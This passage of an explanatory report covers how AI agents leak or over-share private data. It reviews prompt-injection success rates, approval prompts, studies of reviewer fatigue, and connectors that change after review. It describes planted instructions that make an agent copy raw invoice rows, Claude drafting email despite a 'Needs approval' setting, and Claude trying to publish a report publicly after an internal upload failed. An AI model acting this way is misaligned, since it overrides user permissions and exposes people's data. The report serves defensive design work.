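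None of the six tests checks an account's sharing settings, adds a new reader after the agent has finished or waits for a background process to open a saved file. A builder can cover these cases by running the same tasks in test accounts with the organisation's real settings, then opening each output as a colleague, as an outside guest and as someone who joined the project a day later. Catching background fetches requires a web server that logs requests and enough time for them to arrive, because Microsoft's background processes took up to eight minutes to fetch the link in ReLeak. This takes more work than running a benchmark, and the results apply only to one organisation's settings, but those settings determine who can read the agent's output.

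### Tests with planted instructions

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo and WASP add an attacker and count how often the agent follows planted instructions. AI developers run similar tests and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks.

OpenAI updated its card for GPT-5.6 on 3 August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and other material succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against the Sol version of the model, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts against Sol. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find them.

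Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack rate yet on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 reports that this smaller model resists attacks better than Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later card, notes a further improvement against indirect injection.

These results are good evidence of progress when a developer runs the same attacks on successive models. They are not the chance that a company will lose data. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages count successful attempts in its own test environments. An attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

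$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 3.77% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes twenty has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. A wording that fails once may always fail, which would lower the attacker's chance, but the attacker can also learn from failures and change the wording, which could raise it.

The attack rate doesn't measure how much the agent could leak, which depends on its tools and data. It also leaves out over-sharing.

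A failure rate of zero applies only to the situations that the testers tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. In the Singapore and Korea tests, one model handled data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs on the six tasks that Singapore had designed. Zero failures in 60 independent runs would imply a true failure rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence. But on the six tasks that Korea had designed, in the same test system, the same model broke at least one data-handling rule in 22 of 55 runs.

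## Asking the user, and keeping the list of observers current

Tests can't cover every message an agent will write, so most products also ask the user before some actions run. But an approval can soon become outdated if the tools change or different people can see the output.

### Which actions products ask about

A common rule lets an agent read freely but makes it ask before changing anything. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists this as one of four settings for connected apps such as Gmail. Anthropic describes three settings for Claude's browser extension and desktop app.

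| Product and setting | Runs without asking | Goes to the user |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, "Always ask" | Nothing | Reads and changes |
| ChatGPT, "Allow read actions" | Reads | Changes |
| ChatGPT, "Allow low-risk actions" | Reads and changes that ChatGPT rates low-risk | Riskier actions, unless ChatGPT refuses them |
| ChatGPT, "Allow all actions" (some apps only) | Every supported action | Nothing |
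| Claude, "Manual" | Nothing | Every action |
| Claude, "Auto" | Actions that pass an automated safety check | Some of the others; Claude blocks the rest |
| Claude, "Skip" | Everything | Nothing |

OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review cover most of the write actions that have exposed data. They include sending a comment or invitation, editing a file and changing sharing settings. But the read-only rule misses leaks through fetched web addresses, so a builder who adopts it should treat any tool that contacts outside servers as a write. Exempting writes that look private is also risky, as shown by the messages Copilot Cowork sent to the user's own inbox without approval.

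Some products ask the user before sharing output with a wider audience. For example, when Claude uses a person's own connectors (the links between an agent and outside services) to answer a request in a shared channel, Anthropic lets that person review every result before it posts, or only those that a sensitive-content check flags.

Agents don't always follow their permission settings. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. When they set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", Claude still created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. People with delegated access to the mailbox may be able to read such a draft before anyone sends it. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, while its agent mode, which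 operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

Products are also starting to ask users less often. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a model would review actions in its coding tool by default on individual and team plans. In October, the company announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans.

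### What a person needs to see

An approval prompt can be accurate and still leave out the reason to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, then ask the user to approve sending it. The prompt shows a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, but not that the file contains the raw rows.

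They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
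| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Telling them in the combined statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows may have helped further, but the sample was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the statement's effect on unsafe approvals could plausibly be anything from a fall of 19.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the statement.

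Real users see far fewer unsafe requests. If one request in a hundred were unsafe and people kept judging at the rates in the last row, then out of 1,000 requests they would approve two or three of the ten unsafe ones and refuse about 140 harmless ones. More likely, they would get used to approving requests and become worse at spotting the unsafe ones.

The statement in this study described the content and the recipient, which is enough for an email. For a calendar event or a shared file, the reviewer also needs to know who else can open it. Listing four hundred colleagues would not help much, so the prompt could name only observers who are not authorised readers. The purchasing manager's prompt might read, "The description contains your price limit. Carla, and anyone who can see her calendar, could read it."

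The software has to work this out correctly, or the user will see a reassuring prompt when she should see a warning. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files the agent made from which sources. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. They recommend linking each statement to the events that support it and showing where the record has gaps.

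### How well people notice leaks

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) was the first study of how well people oversee agents' privacy decisions. Its 300 American participants each wrote a message or social media post for an invented situation, such as answering their mother's questions about work. They then compared their own text with an agent's version, which always contained sensitive details. The researchers did not mention privacy until participants had chosen.

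Almost half of participants (48.0%) preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. They then rated how harmful revealing each detail would be. Their own drafts revealed an average of 15.7% of the details they considered harmful to reveal, while the agent's versions they accepted revealed 55.0%. Only 28.3% of participants rejected the agent's version and gave privacy as a reason. Many of the others judged it by its tone or wording.

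The 55.0% figure includes participants who called both versions good, which is a weaker commitment than sending the agent's version. If only a clear preference for the agent's version counts as accepting it, the figure falls to 38.4%, still more than double the rate in people's own drafts. Participants also wrote their own version first, which may have made them more careful than a user who sees only the agent's.

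Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people on a whole day of agent actions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action. A second saw only the ten that a model had referred to them, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. When the prompts appeared, participants approved these shares of the unrequested actions:

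| Unrequested action | Approve everything | Model refers some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The participants who set their own rules did worst, though Yan had expected such rules to help. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why this group did worst. Even so, a builder shouldn't assume that people will set firm limits just because they can set rules.

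### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe.

A controlled experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. During a coding session, researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

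The testers' own data wasn't at stake, and Anthropic benefits when its agents can work without interruption. The experiment also covered dangerous commands in general, so it doesn't measure how well people notice leaks. But the decline fits earlier research on security warnings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises that research as showing that repeated exposure can reduce attention.

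Anthropic's automated check also looks up who can see some outputs. Before Claude Code sends code to a repository or opens a pull request, the check determines whether the destination is public, private or trusted. In one case inside the company, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, and the check blocked its attempt to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A builder whose agent writes to calendars or shared folders would need a similar lookup for those destinations.

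The best reason to ask people is that some decisions are theirs to make. Only the purchasing manager can decide to tell Carla the price limit, and participants in the 2024 study disagreed about which disclosures were harmful. People can also judge well when a prompt describes a consequence they recognise. In Yan's study, nearly 80% of the people who reviewed every action refused the public post about travel.

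So it makes sense to ask the user about few actions and describe each one fully. Software can allow writes that pass the permitted-flow check and ask only about the rest. Prudentia's low number of interventions with GPT-5 suggests that a capable model can keep these questions rare. The user should still be able to see which actions ran without a question, since the lists may be wrong.

An agent can prompt the user less often by remembering past answers. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that ChatGPT asks for confirmation every time it updates a Notion page, although they always agree. They suggest permanent approval for selected pages, or approval for 30 minutes at a time. But Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and that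 products shouldn't treat them as a stable preference. A permanent approval also stays in force when new people gain access to the page.

### Connectors that change after approval

An administrator may approve a connector after reviewing its tools, and its supplier may then add more. In PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, the company reports tracking 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026. It found changes in 931 of them (37%):

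| Change to existing connectors | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools | 1,686 |
| Tools with rewritten descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that accept different inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New permission scopes (kinds of account access that a connector requests) | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the server address they use | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools able to write | 21 |
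| Individual tools that changed from read-only to able to write | 12 |

The 37% figure covers connector changes of every kind, so the headline of Antipov's news report of 21 July, that the permissions of a third of connectors changed, is overstated. Fewer than 1% of the connectors went from read-only to able to write. Many of the other changes are probably routine development, and PromptArmor, which sells connector monitoring, doesn't link any of them to an actual leak.

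But a few popular connectors changed enough to make an earlier review useless. Slack's went from 14 tools to 32 and can now create channels and invite people, which lets an agent add observers to an existing conversation. Google Drive's gained tools that share and overwrite files, and Dropbox's went from three write tools to ten.

A change to a tool's inputs can cause over-sharing even if the agent behaves as before. A tool that only had a field for an email address might now also have fields for a name, address and phone number, and the agent may fill them all in.

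The supplier may also pass data to another company. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to use a second AI service to answer requests. Antipov gives the example of Zoom, which may pass a search for a meeting to outside models. If a supplier starts doing this after the review, the list of observers will be missing a company that receives the data.

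### When the audience changes

New readers can also gain access without any change to the connector. Suppose the agent saves a supplier comparison in a folder that only the purchasing manager and Ben can open. Three months later, a colleague adds Carla to the folder so she can see some technical drawings, and she can now read the comparison too. The permitted-flow check was correct when the agent saved the file.

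If $O(t)$ is the set of observers at time $t$ and the agent saves an item at time $t_0$, the check establishes only that $O(t_0) \subseteq A$. To keep the item from leaking, the organisation needs

$$\bigcup_{t \ge t_0} O(t) \subseteq A$$

for as long as the item exists. The set $A$ can change as well. If Ben moves to another department, he may no longer be allowed to know the price limit, although he can still open the folder.

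A check made when the agent saves an item can't guarantee that only the intended readers will ever see it, because nobody knows who will join later. A builder can reduce the risk by recording each saved item's location and a label listing its intended readers, then regularly comparing the label with the current sharing settings. If the settings give access to anyone not on the label, the software can move the item or alert its owner. A new reader may already have seen the item by then, so the most sensitive text is better kept out of shared places.

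Approvals also need to be rechecked. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a call again if its arguments change after the user has reviewed it. A builder can extend this to observers by storing the list of them with the approval and asking the user again if the list has grown.

### What administrators can control

Products offer more help with managing new tools than with tracking new readers of an agent's output. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a "New actions" setting for many ChatGPT apps, which lets an administrator enable all new actions, only new read actions, or none. Enabling none is safest for an agent that handles private data, since even a new read action might contact an outside server. The setting leaves existing actions enabled, so the administrator still has to watch for changes to the inputs they accept.

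ChatGPT's combined actions for Google Drive, Docs, Sheets and Slides are on by default on Business plans, but off on Enterprise and Edu plans until an administrator enables them. Workspace Agents, which organisations build in ChatGPT, follow separate settings that each agent's builder chooses.

On Anthropic's developer platform, tools from Model Context Protocol servers require approval by default, so a tool that a supplier adds later can't run unnoticed unless the developer has changed the setting. In Claude's own apps, an organisation's administrators can limit each connector to certain groups and, for many connectors, block the tools that write. Claude also has the same permissions as the user in the connected service, which limits what it can read but not who can see the copies it makes.

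When an enabled ChatGPT action needs a new permission scope, Google Workspace separately checks whether the organisation has approved that scope, according to OpenAI. New scopes don't end existing connections, so an administrator who wants to end access has to disconnect the account or withdraw the approval.

Withdrawing a permission can be harder than granting it. Michael and Roesner found that old Claude Cowork sessions still had access to a folder when the user reopened them, and the app offered no way to revoke that access. Only six of the 21 research systems they surveyed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

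None of these controls alerts anyone when a colleague shares a calendar or joins a project. OpenAI records every app call in its compliance logs, which can show an administrator what the agent wrote and when. The administrator has to check the sharing settings in the calendar or file service to find out who can read that output now.
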